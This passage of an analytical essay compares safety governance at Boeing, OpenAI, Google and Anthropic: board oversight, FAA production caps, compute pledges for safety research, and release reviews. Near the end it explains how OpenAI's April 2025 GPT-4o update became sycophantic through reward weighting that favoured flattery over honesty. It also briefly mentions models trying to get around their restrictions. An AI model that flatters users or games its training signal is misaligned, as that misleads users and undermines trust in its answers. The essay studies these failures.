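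Zurn found the allegations against Boeing's directors "remarkably similar" and let the main claim proceed in September 2021. None of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. The audit committee handled risk, but mostly financial risk. Safety was not a regular item at board meetings. The board's first call after the first crash was optional. At its two-day meeting in December 2018, the board spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash and other matters. In February 2019 it decided to delay any investigation of its own, and the second aircraft crashed less than three weeks later.

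The board also had no channel for warnings. Boeing had an internal Safety Review Board, but it had no link to the directors, and employees' complaints about the MAX never reached them. The directors depended on the chief executive to decide what information they received. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have a fatal MCAS crash every two to three years unless Boeing corrected the software. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own analysis, but the chief executive told the directors that the MAX was safe.

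The directors replied that they had followed the FAA's certification of the aircraft. Zurn answered that they had done so to track production and revenue, and that complying with a regulator's rules does not show that a board monitors safety itself. She also inferred that oversight missing from the board's records had not happened, as the law firm Weil (2021) pointed out to its clients. She inferred that directors knew of the gap partly from an email that one of them, Arthur Collins, sent after the second crash. He proposed a whole meeting on quality and recalled that another company's board had begun every meeting with product safety. That is a generous inference from an email written so late, but at this stage a judge must draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiffs' favour.

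For the same reason, the ruling only allowed the case to continue and did not find the allegations true. There was never a trial. The directors agreed to a $237.5m settlement, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, because in law the company was the injured party. The families of the dead had to bring separate claims. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to create an ombudsperson to whom employees could take concerns.

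Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021) placed the *Boeing* decision in a series of recent cases in which oversight claims about product safety survived motions to dismiss. Directors of a company with one obvious, deadly risk now have good reason to put that risk on the board's agenda. But the case was a weak financial deterrent, because the settlement was smaller than Boeing's average daily revenue in 2018 and the directors did not pay it.

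### The safety committee and the door plug

Boeing's board had begun to fill the gaps in its safety oversight well before the ruling. In April 2019 it set up a temporary committee to examine how the company designed and built aircraft, although only one director attended more than half of the committee's 18 fact-finding sessions. In August the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, and in September it created an organisation to investigate employees' safety concerns and report them to the directors. The permanent committee's stated purpose was to assist the board in its oversight. OpenAI later gave its board's safety committee a stronger role, with the power to delay a release.

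On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at the Renton plant, the one Pierson had complained about, had opened the panel for a repair. Because they left no record of doing so, the new reporting lines could not have passed on a warning about it.

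One accident can't show that the committee was useless, since it may have prevented others. Better evidence comes from a panel of outside experts that Congress ordered in 2020. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'* notes that the blowout did not prompt the panel's review, which was already under way. The panel's report, which the FAA published, drew on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews.

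The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It described a "disconnect" on safety culture between senior management and the rest of the company. Koenig (2024) reported that employees who checked aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation, and that constant changes to safety training and procedures confused staff. Isidore and Wallace (2024), in *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*, quoted the panel as finding no "objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" that matched Boeing's claims. The FAA accepted every recommendation, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

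The review covered 2009 to early 2024, according to Aviation News' *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*, so it does not cleanly compare Boeing before and after 2019. But the interviews took place years after the board created its safety committee, and the people who check aircraft still feared retaliation. Some employees were apparently afraid to use the channel the directors had set up.

In March 2024 Boeing also announced that safety and quality would determine 60% of annual bonuses for managers, executives and other non-union staff in its commercial aircraft business. Financial results had previously determined 75%. The 60% share is far larger than the share Microsoft gave to security, and the change directly addresses the kind of reward that the MAX's chief engineer received for keeping to schedule. But a measure based on recorded defects would have missed a door plug that workers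 opened without recording it.

### The cap on production

After the blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month and required FAA approval for any increase. The limit rose to 42 in October 2025. In May 2026 the FAA supported a rise to 47, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. AviationPros describes the October decision as lifting the cap, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* describes output as still capped at 42 in May 2026. In practice, Boeing has needed the FAA's agreement for each increase.

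Before the latest increase, Boeing tested its production system at the higher rate, FAA inspectors reviewed the production lines, and Boeing and the FAA held a final "capstone review". Boeing plans to raise monthly output by five aircraft about every six months. It has approval to build 47 a month but has been slow to stabilize at that rate because wing production has lagged, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. In May, chief executive Kelly Ortberg was already cautious about the next increase, to 52, according to CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*.

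The FAA's production cap stays in force unless the FAA changes it, whereas a board committee has to act to slow production. If the committee hears nothing, or hears of a problem and hesitates, the factory keeps running at the rate management chose. Boeing cannot waive the cap, and it publishes its deliveries every month, so outsiders can roughly check that it is complying.

The cap also gives Boeing's managers a financial reason to do safety work. Moving from 38 to 47 aircraft a month means 108 more a year, and Boeing needs the cash to pay down debt. Under the cap, it must satisfy the inspectors before it can build them. Failing the inspectors also costs more as demand grows, because Boeing has to postpone more sales. By contrast, the shareholder settlement was a fixed sum that insurers paid once.

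This appears to have affected planning. In 2018 Boeing aimed to build 57 MAX aircraft a month. In May 2026 Ortberg told investors, who would probably have preferred a higher number, that the Renton plant could not reach that rate "with our current safety and quality processes", so Boeing was opening another line elsewhere.

The cap is still a crude control because it limits how many aircraft Boeing builds without ensuring that they are built well. Workers can leave out bolts at any production rate. The cap also came only after an accident, and it depends on the FAA's willingness to enforce it. Before the crashes, FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In July 2026, the FAA relaxed another control after an eight-month review, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*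 (Walsh, 2026). Boeing may again issue the airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, so its own employees certify that each one is fit to fly, even though the company has an interest in delivering it.

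## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of its compute to research on controlling future AI systems. It left unclear what the 20% was a share of, which made the promise harder to check than Boeing's production cap, which outsiders can check by counting deliveries. OpenAI shut down the team at the centre of the promise within a year.

### The July 2023 wording

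OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a team to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

The Superalignment team needed the compute because it planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research roughly as well as a person, and then run it on a vast number of machines. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and co-wrote the post. Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

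OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It also said the team's work would be in addition to its existing work to make products such as ChatGPT safer.

### What the 20% was a share of

OpenAI's pledge covered 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, though the South China Morning Post described it more broadly as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI's compute has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier.

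Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and tripled it every year. It would have 100 units in the first year, then 300, 900 and 2,700, for a total of 4,000 unit-years over four years (a unit-year is one unit running for a year). The table shows how much of that total the pledge would cover under four readings.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of 4,000 |
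|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| 20 units in every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20 unit-years in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 unit-years in all, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |

Under the most generous reading, safety research would get forty times as much compute as under the least generous. If OpenAI's capacity only doubled each year, the total would be 1,500 unit-years, and the 2% and 0.5% would become 5.3% and 1.3%. "Secured" might also include machines that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would raise the starting figure.

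The phrase "secured to date" rules out the first reading, but it doesn't settle which of the others OpenAI meant. One person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that there was never a clear method of calculation. According to this person, even the team could not tell whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

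OpenAI could reasonably leave most of the compute until the end, because the team had to build its automated researcher before it could run many copies. But on a late schedule, the promise would take very little of OpenAI's computing power. In the fourth year of the example, its whole fleet could supply all 20 unit-years in under three days. A late schedule also means that nobody can show before July 2027 that OpenAI has broken the promise.

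### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

Kahn interviewed about half a dozen people who knew how the team worked. They described two ways of getting compute at OpenAI. Each team had a regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects.

According to these people, the Superalignment team never received a special allocation. It got far less than 20% through the ordinary budget, and leaders routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

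If this account is right, the pledge had little effect on how OpenAI planned. A four-year promise spans about sixteen quarterly budgets, and in each one managers can postpone safety research without formally breaking the promise. The team had to request more compute and persuade someone to approve it, so it got no more if nobody acted. If the compute had been reserved for the safety team, other teams would have had to ask to use it.

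The sources also thought the team's access to computing power depended on Sutskever's standing in the company. He voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five sources said the shortage of computing power then grew worse, though another said the team had been short of it from the beginning.

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that its research was getting harder to do. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and promised to keep raising the standard of safety work. They emphasized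 testing models under development more than theoretical work about future ones.

Leike's statement is the strongest evidence of a shortage, because he signed it and had run the team, but he gave no percentage. The claims about how little the team received, and who refused its requests, come from anonymous sources. They told Kahn they feared losing their jobs or vested shares. That is a good reason for anonymity, but anonymity makes their accounts harder to check. The sources agreed on the main point but disagreed on when the trouble began, as people often do when recalling events separately.

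In 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more exact estimate in an investigation of Altman for The New Yorker. They found that the team had received only 1% to 2% of compute, according to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of the article by the news aggregator daily.dev. Farrow and Marantz may have spoken to some of the same people as Kahn, so the two reports are not necessarily independent.

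The 2% in the table is an average over four years of fast growth, but the team lasted only ten months, so this actual share of 1% to 2% doesn't show that OpenAI kept its word. In the first year, 20 units would have been about a fifth of capacity, and even 20 unit-years spread evenly over the four years would have been about 5%. A share of 1% to 2% is consistent with the promise only if it meant that nearly all the compute would arrive at the end. OpenAI may therefore not have broken the literal promise by May 2024, but there is little sign that it had a plan for keeping it.

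### What OpenAI told the Senate

On 22 July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if so, what steps it was taking. They asked OpenAI to state the percentage it was actually providing only if its answer was no.

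OpenAI answered yes, saying in a reply signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, that it would uphold the promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Because it said yes, it did not have to answer the question about the actual share. Altman added in a post, which NDTV reproduced, that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company".

OpenAI had some basis for this, since the 20% was never a budget for the Superalignment team alone and OpenAI had said from the start that many teams would contribute. But in 2023 the stated purpose was superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI had distinguished from its existing work on product safety. Under the 2024 description, computing power used to test ChatGPT could count toward the 20%, so OpenAI could meet part of the pledge with work it would have done anyway. OpenAI also changed the time limit from four years to "multi-year".

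These changes were possible because only OpenAI's management decided what the pledge meant. The executives who had to find compute for products and other research also decided how much safety research received. The pledge set no binding date or measurement, and because it had no quarterly minimum, they could provide less without a waiver. The public learned of the shortage from a resignation and from anonymous sources.

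### Google's error budget

A company can write a number into a rule that largely enforces itself. Google's error budget, for example, halts a service's releases once the service has failed too often. A 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of failure over a 30-day month.

Google defines what counts as a failure before anything goes wrong, and its systems count failures continuously. An outage that affects half of all requests for an hour counts as 30 minutes of downtime, which uses up about 69% of the month's budget for failures. Under Thurgood's example policy, any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review with at least one top-priority repair. The team must also work on reliability if errors it misclassified would have taken the service below its target.

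Thurgood notes that changes cause about 70% of Google's outages, so halting releases by default removes the most common source of failure while the team makes repairs. The halt also gives engineers permission to work on reliability without having to justify the time. Google suggests waiting until a service has regained about 20% of its budget before releasing again, so that one small fault doesn't immediately halt releases a second time.

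People still have to apply the rule. Under an escalation policy that Google Cloud published, reliability engineers block releases when a service has exhausted its 30-day budget and nobody has found the cause. If the service exhausts a 90-day budget and the cause is unknown, they go to senior executives, who can take engineers from other work. This leaves room for argument about the cause, because a team that quickly explains an outage may be able to keep releasing. But the engineers who impose the block are separate from the people who want to release.

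Google also settles most exceptions in advance. In Thurgood's policy, a team may keep developing features if the failures came from another team's service and that team has already frozen its own releases, or if the failures came from testers who deliberately overloaded the system. These exceptions are narrow enough for an outsider to check whether they apply, unlike a general exception for business need.

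An AI developer would find it hard to manage the risk of catastrophe in this way, because the method assumes that some failures are acceptable, and nobody would allow a developer a set number of disasters each month. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a talk by Google staff, one speaker credits the founder of Google's reliability group with realising that 100% is the wrong target for almost any service. A customer whose request fails can usually try again.

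Google can also judge how reliable a service is from its frequent small failures. A developer can't learn its risk of catastrophe this way, because a decade without one is weak evidence of safety, as in the example of the product team. A catastrophe might be the first clear sign that the developer had exceeded its budget.

A developer can instead count events that might come before a disaster, such as failed safety tests or attempts by a model to get around its restrictions. These events are common enough to measure, but their link to disaster is uncertain, and a team under pressure can reduce the count by testing less.

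None of this excuses the vagueness of OpenAI's pledge, which was about compute rather than harm. The software that assigns jobs to machines already records who is using them. A company could set a minimum share of compute for safety research over any four-week period, and program that software not to start new training runs for more capable models while the share is below the minimum. Blocking those runs would also leave machines free for safety researchers. The company would have to decide in advance what happens when researchers don't need their full share. It could, for example, let them save the unused hours for later.

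*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models where extra compute for safety should come from. In the model, a developer divides its compute among safety research, capability research (work that makes models more powerful) and serving customers. If the extra compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would give up the 20%, so the team had to compete with everyone else for compute.

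Gan found that, among the fixed-share rules he tested, a developer lost little by committing before it knew how productive safety research would be, unless that research also advanced capabilities. Under his main assumptions, safety research should also receive its customer-funded compute early, which cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one version of the model and from 25% to 14% in another. These figures are not forecasts, because the starting risks are assumptions, but they count against leaving most of the compute until the fourth year.

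### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic published the kind of figure the senators had wanted. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covered how much of the company's research AI systems carry out, how well it oversees them and how it divides its compute. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

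Press accounts disagree about what the 12% measures. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* agree with Soni that it is safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead treats it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, in which case it would not measure safety work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* combines the two numbers into a range of 6% to 12% for "safety monitoring". That description is too narrow, since Infobae lists alignment research and evaluations among the work Anthropic counted.

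Soni's reading is probably correct because three outlets share it, and two of them published within a day of Anthropic's post. But news outlets often rely on each other, so the 12% is less certain than the 6%, which Soni, Infobae, Business Today and EconoTimes all agree on.

Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% are shares of different things. Anthropic's figure leaves out the compute that serves customers, while OpenAI's covered everything it had secured by July 2023. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a developer that uses 68% of its compute for research and development. If Anthropic's proportions were similar, 6% of its research compute would be about 4% of its total. Anthropic's figure also describes a single week and is not a promise about future weeks. The company paused some of its riskier training that summer, so the share in other weeks may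 have been quite different.

The result also depends on what counts as safety. Soni reports that Anthropic classified work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, so its figure is conservative. Dean and Larsen would go further and classify any work that advances capabilities as capability work, even if its main purpose is safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err toward classifying work as capability work, because companies may relabel their work to avoid a limit on capability research. A company with a minimum share for safety would have the same incentive, since labeling doubtful projects as safety would help it reach the minimum.

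Dean and Larsen propose a way to check how a developer divides its compute. The developer would log every job with its owner, chip type and time used, convert different chips to a common unit, and sort the jobs by purpose. Every two weeks it would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that are not capability research, and a third-party auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version would work against a company determined to cheat, but they believe that with additional measures an auditor could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the entire share used for safety at a company like Anthropic.

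Even an accurately reported share can mislead, because safety researchers can get more compute while their share of it falls. If a company's total compute triples and safety's share drops from 6% to 4%, its safety researchers have twice as much compute. Tracking both the share and the amount over time shows whether safety is keeping pace with the company's other work and whether researchers can run larger experiments. It doesn't show whether managers change a product because of the results.

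Safety work requires people as well as compute. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledged that some safety research relies more on human expertise. In August 2026 Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A transfer of that size is a real sacrifice for the business because it takes people away from new features, but it would barely change a measure of research compute. Those engineers count as reserved resources only if product managers can't take them back when a launch is running late.

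## OpenAI's release reviews, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI required safety checks before model releases, but attached no such condition to its compute pledge. Between 2022 and 2025 it set up a review board with Microsoft, wrote a frontier safety framework and ran several kinds of tests before each launch. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and had 500 million weekly users by April 2025. As its use grew, delaying a release cost far more and a bad release affected far more people.

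### A safety board shared with Microsoft

Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its own products. In an update for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, OpenAI explained that the two companies had created a joint Deployment Safety Board, which approves decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold. On paper, this is stronger than Microsoft's security review, because a company that wants to release a model also has to satisfy people outside the company.

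The board could only review what the companies brought to it. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the paper he had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board found out about the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

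Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the India tests had not used any OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the board had approved it. According to a later version of the Times story, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), Shaw acknowledged after publication that Microsoft had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. The claim that the test lacked the board's approval is therefore well supported, but Kokotajlo's account of the board's inaction is second-hand.

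Microsoft had a reason to want an early test, since some faults appear only when the public uses a product, and a small trial is a sensible way to look for them. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said in February 2023, in a remark that NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes critically. But the people at OpenAI who knew the model best warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a Bing chatbot on unreleased GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The joint board was the obvious place to settle that disagreement before the trial began.

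OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also reportedly twice misinformed colleagues about safety reviews. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, drawing on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, recounts that in the winter of 2022 he told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes testimony that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, gave in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Altman had incorrectly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth.

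Musk's lawyer contended that the model was GPT-4 Turbo. David Schizer, a governance expert who testified at the trial, was asked to assume that this was true. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said a board cannot accept such conduct, regardless of how the model turns out. Musk runs a competing AI company and had an interest in making OpenAI look bad, but Murati testified under oath and had been in charge of the technology.

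In these cases, models were allegedly released without going through the testers, so better tests would not have helped. The remedy is to control the release itself. Deployment software could block any model that lacks a recorded approval, much as Microsoft's engineering defaults now block components from unapproved sources. An executive who believes that lawyers have granted an exemption could be required to get it from them in writing, with a copy to the safety board.

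### The Preparedness Framework

In December 2023 OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, a frontier safety framework that covered its own decisions whether or not Microsoft was involved (OpenAI, 2023). Testers would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four risk areas, before and after OpenAI added safeguards such as training the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place.

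The framework also created a Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several parts of the company, to review the results. The group would send its reports to management and the board of directors at the same time. Management would decide, but the board could reverse the decision, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI promised regular safety drills to test itself against "the pressures of our business and our own culture", as quoted by Lokmat Times.

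OpenAI revised the framework on 15 April 2025, reducing its four levels to two, High and Critical (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It has Critical capability if it could open unprecedented routes, for example by helping an expert design a new kind of pathogen. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

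| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas tested | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical threats; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Medium or lower, after safeguards | If High, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | High or lower, after safeguards | If Critical, safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development too |
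| Final decision | Management; the board may reverse it | Management, with a board committee overseeing major releases |
| Exception for competitors' conduct | None | Yes, under stated conditions |

Under the revised procedure, staff write a report on what the model can do. If the model reaches a threshold, they write another on how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group reads the reports and estimates the remaining risk. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone he designates, then makes the decision.

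The people who assess the evidence therefore cannot stop a release themselves. The chief executive can, but is also responsible for OpenAI's products and revenue. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) base the conclusion in their title on what the framework requires. OpenAI could reduce a good deal of risk by following the framework conscientiously, but it would also allow a chief executive to accept a weak safeguard despite advice not to.

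AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearer and better structured than the old one, but objected that the sections on safeguards barely specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If people make 10,000 dangerous requests a year, a safeguard that blocks 90% of them lets through 1,000, and one that blocks 99.9% lets through ten. Somebody might consider either sufficient. In OpenAI's defence, nobody knows in advance which safeguards will exist or how attackers will respond, so a fixed percentage could soon become meaningless. A company could still state the level it requires for each release and explain any reduction from the last one.

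### If a competitor goes first

The 2025 revision lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

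The case for this clause is that restraint by one company may prevent little harm once a careless rival has released an equally capable model. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with an attack, and 95 of them would use the rival's model if OpenAI's refused. OpenAI's safeguards would then stop only five of them, while still blocking some legitimate biologists and security researchers. OpenAI would also lose customers to the less careful company. And if a company is going to relax a promise under competitive pressure anyway, it is better to publish the terms beforehand. The clause at least partly answers the problem of time inconsistency, because OpenAI set the conditions for retreat before it needed them.

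One objection is that OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold while it is losing business, and words such as "comparable" and "meaningfully" give it wide discretion. Another is that every developer can reason in the same way. Each company's decision adds little risk given what the others have done, but together they leave an attacker with five unprotected models instead of one. Persuading the first careless developer to improve would then achieve almost nothing. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how much it can weaken its safeguards, but the limit is loose if the rival has hardly any.

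The clause seems most defensible when a rival has published a model that anyone can download and modify, because nobody can recall those copies. If the rival instead runs the model on its own servers, it may add safeguards within weeks, and OpenAI's adjustment could outlast the reason for it. An expiry date like the one Microsoft recommends for security exceptions would deal with this. OpenAI announced no adjustment under the clause in 2025.

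### Less time to test

Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts to attack the model over six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon.

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big opportunity to apply the Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. One person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." Management had set the launch date and invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

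OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It had also held back some of the model's audio and video features for further work. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

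Most of the employees who complained had expected the model to pass, and it did, with an overall score of medium. The Decoder suggested that either OpenAI was reckless or its managers thought people exaggerated the dangers of current models. The second would explain why managers saw little harm in a short test. But if everyone expects a pass and the party is already arranged, testers who find something ambiguous in the last two days need unusual confidence to report it as a reason for delay. NASA's engineers faced a similar problem, as each successful flight made the next objection harder to sustain.

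In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the work, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, down from months in the past. Some testers had less than a week before the planned release of o3, a model designed to reason at length before answering. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model rather than the one it released.

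OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that the versions it tested were basically identical to those it launched. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The 2025 framework uses both automated tests, which can keep up with frequent releases, and slower studies by experts.

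This reply is partly convincing. A computer can ask a model thousands of questions overnight, so calendar time is a poor measure of how much testing took place. Most of the outside testers whom Sherwood News interviewed in 2024 also found OpenAI's process robust and thought the company took safety seriously. But automated tests mainly ask questions that somebody has already written. White was an expert who made his discovery by experimenting with the model and connecting it to scientific papers. That kind of work is slow, so a one-week search would probably have missed a danger that people needed two months to find in GPT-4.

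The problem with GPT-4o's release review was the fixed launch date. OpenAI's written rule required approval before release, but testers who wanted more time had to argue for it. OpenAI could avoid this by setting a minimum testing period that starts when the final version is ready. A late model would then delay the launch instead of shortening the tests. Microsoft likewise scheduled its final security review weeks ahead of release.

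### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, nine days after publishing the revised framework, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published an unusually candid explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

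The fault began in training. OpenAI had a model write several answers to a question, scored them, and adjusted the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combined several signals, including whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

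Suppose, for example, that a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while the flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even if nobody decided that the model should flatter people.

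OpenAI then put the model through its usual checks. Automated tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. OpenAI also tested for hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, and for deception, but mainly to track progress. It had research projects on emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy.

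OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The company looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new model. For judging sycophancy, this result was worse than no information, because people often enjoy flattery and the sycophancy was probably raising the new model's scores.

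Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The company had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

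In November 2025, The New York Times reported a clearer warning: users in the A/B test had been more likely to return to the new version daily, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found that version too eager to validate people and keep conversations going. According to three employees, the team had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as a formal flag. If the Times is right, OpenAI's staff had identified the problem as sycophancy, and the company gave their finding too little weight in its release process.

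OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and monitored the results over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

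The quick withdrawal limited the damage and is a fair argument for releasing ordinary updates without months of study. But OpenAI could not undo whatever people had done on the model's advice during those days. Withdrawal would also be a much weaker remedy for a model that had already helped someone build a weapon.

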